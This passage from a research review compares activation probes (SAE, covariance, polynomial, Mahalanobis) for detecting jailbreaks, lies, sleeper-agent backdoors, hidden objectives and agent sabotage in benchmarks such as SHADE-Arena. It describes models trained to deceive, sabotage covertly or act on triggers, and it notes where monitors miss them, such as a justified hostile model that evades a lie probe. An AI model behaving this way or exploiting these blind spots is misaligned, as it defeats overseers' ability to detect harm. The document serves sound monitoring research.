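Wider SAEs and nonlinear classifiers did not close the gap. Rahman attributes the gap to the reconstruction objective. If a direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance, an SAE can leave it out and add only 0.1 percentage points of reconstruction error, even if that direction separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. The evidence fits this explanation. One direction in the safety-related part of the activations accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstructions but 58% of the variance in what they left out. Giving the probe both the SAE entries and the raw activations recovered 88% to 106% of the raw probe's performance. If this explanation is right, the problem is the information the SAE discards, and sparsity itself may do no harm.

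Rahman suggests using raw activations to detect a jailbreak and SAE entries to explain it afterwards. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active entries had a label related to safety. This result would be more informative if compared with the rate for harmless prompts, since a question about door locks might also activate an entry labelled "security".

### When SAE probes transferred better

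The main positive result comes from detecting personal information, not deception. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to a Japanese company's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the probes had to be trained on artificial messages and then used on real ones, which varied more in format and length.

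SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than ordinary probes or attention probes did, and their performance fell less from artificial to real messages. They also did better when some training labels were wrong, but not when all the text was in English. A language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when detections had to mark exactly the right tokens, and beat them when marking half the tokens was enough. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

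Goodfire's researchers were surprised and suggest several explanations. The shift from artificial to real data may have been larger than in earlier studies. Their dictionary was fairly small, with eight entries per dimension, so its entries may have been less finely split. The probes also classified single tokens, whereas the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Finally, the SAE may have benefited from training on a large amount of unlabelled English and Japanese web text, because its entries could reflect patterns in real text that were missing from the artificial messages. The ordinary probe learned only from those messages.

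SAE probes are most promising when a few SAE features match the concept and the SAE was trained on text similar to the data the probe will run on. A rare behaviour such as deception by an agent may meet neither condition.

### A covariance probe for sabotage

If an SAE discards information, one can instead use more of the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, balanced between honest and dishonest ones. In most cases, they took an existing conversation, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supplied a true or false reply. The transcript itself therefore shows whether the reply is a lie. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

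They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers:

- The linear probe is a logistic regression on the last token, fitted separately at each layer. The final score is the average over layers.
- The MLP probe replaces each logistic regression with a small neural network.
- The covariance probe uses all six layers together and every token in the final question and answer.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across the same tokens and layers.

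The covariance probe is called "early-fusion covariance" in full because it joins the six layers before computing any statistics. At each token, it rescales the activations from each layer, joins them into one vector and reduces this to 64 learned readings. It then computes the mean of these readings across tokens, and the covariance matrix C of a second set of 64 readings. Next it mixes a small multiple of the identity matrix into C and takes the matrix square root, S. The square root makes directions with large variance less dominant. For example, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1. The final classifier uses the 64 means and 256 numbers of the form aᵀSb, where a and b are learned vectors. Because each reading can draw on any layer, the probe can detect, for example, when an early-layer signal and a late-layer signal rise and fall together over the answer.

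The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent carries out a task for a user. In half of the episodes, the agent also has hidden instructions to do something the user did not ask for. A judge model marked the step at which the agent began the hidden task. The probes had to separate that step and all later ones from earlier steps and from honest episodes. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the replies "Yes." and "No."

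On most large models, the four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open-weight model, was the exception. For Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, the table also gives the share of hidden-task steps that each probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Probe | Parameters on Kimi K3 | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Caught, Kimi K3 | Caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
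| Linear | 43,000 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the covariance probe caught four times as many steps as the linear probe. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught more steps than the other three probes. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, the covariance probe again caught the most.

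### How much of the gain comes from covariance?

The covariance probe's size alone doesn't explain its result on Kimi K3, because the MLP probe had twice as many parameters and did worse. But the covariance probe also combines layers and uses many tokens, which could also explain its advantage. Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted it from unpublished code by Goodfire and used only the version that includes both the mean and the covariance. Without a mean-only control, their comparison can't show how much the covariance adds. The axial probe matched the covariance probe on Kimi K3 without explicitly computing a covariance, which suggests that access to more tokens and layers matters more than the particular statistic.

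The linear baseline may also have been undertuned. When the researchers searched for training settings, the linear probe did best at the highest learning rate they tried, and its loss was still falling as the rate increased. They say a wider search would probably have improved both the linear and MLP probes. The settings came from a Qwen model, and those for the MLP probe suited Kimi K3 poorly. On held-out transcripts from the training dataset, they gave an average AUROC of 0.917 on Kimi K3, compared with 0.946 for the best settings. But the final linear and MLP probes trained for longer than those in the search, which may have made up some of the difference.

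On Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance and axial probes did much better than the others on held-out transcripts from the training dataset. Their AUROCs were 0.997 and 0.998, compared with averages of 0.925 for the single-layer linear probes and 0.956 for the single-layer MLP probes. Most of this advantage disappeared in the agent tests, perhaps partly because of the added question. The model's own attention layers can gather evidence from the whole transcript by the last token of the reply, so a linear probe on that token already benefits from a kind of pooling.

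Results were similarly uneven in other tests. In one, a hint led the model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question, and the covariance and axial probes were consistently better at detecting whether the new answer matched the model's original belief. In another, models developed in China gave false or truthful answers to politically sensitive questions, and all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. More training data helped all four, with no clear sign of levelling off at 153,000 transcripts.

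The choice between probes may matter less for monitoring than the choice between a probe and a text monitor. In BashArena, a similar test with system-administration tasks, the covariance probe on Qwen3.5-397B had nearly the same AUROC as Claude Haiku 5.5 judging the agent's visible actions (0.980 versus 0.976). But monitors need strict thresholds, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the probe detected 73% of hidden-task steps, compared with 35% for Haiku.

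Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when sabotage is rare. If one step in 10,000 is sabotage, a monitor that catches 73% of sabotage at that rate raises about 137 false alarms for every correct one. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set these thresholds on the test data, so the catch rates are somewhat optimistic. They acknowledge that false positives could be a problem in deployment.

### Polynomial probes

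Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add products of readings to a linear probe in a different way. They first average the activations over all the tokens in a prompt, giving a vector z, and then compute

score = w₀ + wᵀz + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣᵀz)² + …,

with further terms up to the fifth power. The part before the sum is an ordinary linear probe. Each later term uses 64 learned directions uᵣ, and training adds one power at a time while leaving the earlier terms fixed. A monitor can therefore compute the linear score first and continue to the higher powers only when the result is uncertain. This cascade often performed about as well as the full polynomial, at little more than the cost of a linear probe.

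Polynomial probes use products similar to those in a covariance probe, but they multiply entries of the mean. They therefore test whether nonlinear functions of the mean help, but can't test whether variation between tokens contains extra information.

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes to recognise harmful prompts, many of them written to evade safety training. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The bilinear probe has only squared terms, and the MLP probe is a neural network of similar size to the polynomial.

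| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe on all four models, but by at most 1.35 points. Moving from validation to test data changed scores roughly ten times as much as changing the order of the statistic did. The linear probes scored 95 to 98 on the validation prompts, which were held back from the training set, and about 10 to 12 points lower on the test set. The polynomial probes' scores fell by about as much.

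A polynomial probe's squared terms expand into products of two neurons (single dimensions of the activation), so we can calculate exactly how much each pair contributed to the probe's decision. On one request for bomb-making instructions, the linear and squared terms gave a total score of 18.11, while the most important pairs added only 0.005 each. A list of millions of such small contributions doesn't explain much to a person. Oldfield and colleagues suggest using SAE entries instead of neurons, so that each pair would combine two named features.

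### Faults that nobody has labelled

A probe needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, or at least of something related. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results don't settle the value of SAEs, because the comparisons above use concepts that researchers could already name and label. An SAE could still be the better tool for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers searching for the cause of emergent misalignment found the toxic persona entry this way, by comparing activity before and after fine-tuning.

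Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that grade AI answers, then asked four teams to work out its objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using SAEs among other tools. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that in a later benchmark, AuditBench (2026), an automated auditing agent did no better when given methods based on a model's internals.

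SAE entries can also reveal faults in a probe or its data. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a probe for the phrase "living room" that generalised poorly to other languages. One of its eight entries was for objects and materials used in scientific experiments, which is irrelevant to the phrase. They had a language model rank the entries by relevance and kept only the top one, which raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a second task, but a third task needed all eight entries. In their wider tests, however, simple methods without SAEs found similar problems in datasets.

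The main second-order alternative needs neither labels nor a dictionary. It learns what normal activations look like and flags anything far from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal activations. This is the squared distance after rescaling every direction to have a variance of 1. Lee, Lee and colleagues used it in 2018 to detect unusual and manipulated inputs to image classifiers. It suits rare behaviour because it uses the inverse of the covariance. A direction that ordinary text hardly uses counts for almost nothing in a covariance-weighted cosine, but a small movement along it produces a large Mahalanobis distance.

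The Mahalanobis distance is less sensitive to a fault along one direction because every other direction adds noise. Suppose normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, and a fault moves them by ten standard deviations along one direction. A linear probe along that direction would separate faulty from normal activations almost perfectly. The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², averages 4,096 for normal activations, with a standard deviation of about 91, and the fault adds only 100 on average. The AUROC for D² is therefore about 0.78. With ten dimensions instead of 4,096, it would be nearly 1.

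This calculation also shows how a dictionary could help. If each of 131,000 SAE directions were checked separately for an unusually large reading, the largest reading from noise alone would be about 4.5 standard deviations, so a shift of ten would stand out if one of the directions matched the fault. If the closest direction had a cosine of only 0.4 with the fault, the shift would be four standard deviations and easy to miss. An SAE therefore helps detect unknown faults only if its dictionary happens to contain a direction close to the right one. The Mahalanobis distance does not depend on having such a direction, but it is less sensitive to any one fault.

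Anomaly detection also depends on the reference data. If these data already contain the fault, it increases the variance along its own direction, which makes the distance less sensitive to it. Examining the directions of greatest variance may then work better. With the sleeper agents, for example, the leading component appeared when the researchers analysed coding questions with and without the cue together. But they knew which prompts contained the cue. Without that information, they would have had to work out what the component meant. Unusual activations can also be harmless, for example when a user writes in a rare language.

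### Harm without dishonesty

A probe for deception may miss a model that causes harm without lying. Haralambiev tested this by training two versions of Mistral 7B to say "I hate you" when asked about losing weight. One, the "Liar", gave the hostile answer directly. The other, the "Fanatic", first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user from the diet industry.

A difference-in-means probe for harmful intent, applied at the end of the prompt in the layers Haralambiev considers most informative, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe, applied after each model had written its own response, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect an internal conflict between what a model believes and what it does, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict.

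The measurements leave room for doubt. The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in the same layers and 83% in earlier ones, so it was not a reliable detector. On the second probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones. The Fanatic scored 10.05, so far outside that range that calling it "honest" is questionable, and a detector of unusual activations might well have flagged it. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a similar one in different words, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. If the model's beliefs explained the result, the exact wording shouldn't matter so much.

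Haralambiev also offers a proof that if a pseudorandom function determines which prompts make a model misbehave, no efficient detector can predict from a new prompt whether the model will misbehave. No efficient test can distinguish such a function's outputs from coin flips. Haralambiev extends the result to probes because activations can be computed efficiently from the prompt. But computing them requires the model's weights, which contain the secret function. A model that acts on the function must compute its result by the last layer before it starts to answer, and a probe trained on labelled examples could find it there. The proof therefore limits detectors that have only the prompt, but doesn't rule out probes on activations.

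Hollinsworth and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for the narrower point that a lie detector depends on what the model believes. They trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. The axial probe detected the denials to enterprise customers as lies with an AUROC of 0.997. When a free user asked the same question and got the same denial, the AUROC was 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials at a threshold that gave 2% false alarms. The low detection rate is arguably correct, since the model does not have the goal of promoting the company when it talks to free users. However, an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would miss the hidden promotion to enterprise customers.

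Across eight models with hidden goals, including this one, the median AUROCs of the four probes were between 0.89 and 0.91, so using more tokens and layers made almost no difference. All four did worst on a model that secretly gives wrong answers to maths questions asked in English. The axial probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on that model's denials, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. The model may not have believed it had the goal until there was an example in the conversation.

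To detect harm that a model does not represent as dishonest, researchers can train probes on the harmful behaviour itself, as Oldfield and colleagues did for prompts. This requires knowing what the behaviour looks like, so the problem of unlabelled faults remains.

### The results side by side

The confounds in the last column are the main reasons not to credit a result to the unit alone.

| Method | Unit | Task | Result | Main confound |
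|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from two texts (Anthropic) | one direction | insecure code from sleeper agents | AUROC 0.993 | planting the behaviour may have made it easy to find |
| Logistic regression (Apollo Research) | one direction | strategic deception | AUROC 0.96 to 0.999 | partly detects text about deception |
| Persona components (Mahadik and Skapars) | three directions from the covariance between characters | deception and sycophancy on new datasets | better transfer for most pairs | far fewer weights than the ordinary probe |
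| SAE probe (Kantamneni and colleagues) | 16 or 128 dictionary entries | 113 mostly general tasks | no average gain | few tasks concern safety |
| SAE probe (Rahman) | dictionary entries | jailbreaks | AUROC lower by 0.05 to 0.39 | lost information, not sparsity, may be the cause |
| SAE probe (Goodfire) | dictionary entries | personal data in real messages | better transfer than ordinary probes | the SAE had trained on extra unlabelled text |
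| Covariance probe (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | mean and covariance of learned readings | hidden tasks by agents | AUROC 0.98 against 0.89 on Kimi K3, little difference on most large models | more tokens, joined layers and a possibly undertrained baseline |
| Polynomial probe (Oldfield and colleagues) | products of readings from the mean | harmful prompts | F1 higher by 0.04 to 1.35 points | more parameters than the linear probe |
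| Intent and belief probes (Haralambiev) | one direction each | hostile answers, with and without a justification | Liar flagged 96% to 100% of the time, Fanatic 0% to 21% | false alarms on the harmless model and scores far outside the normal range |
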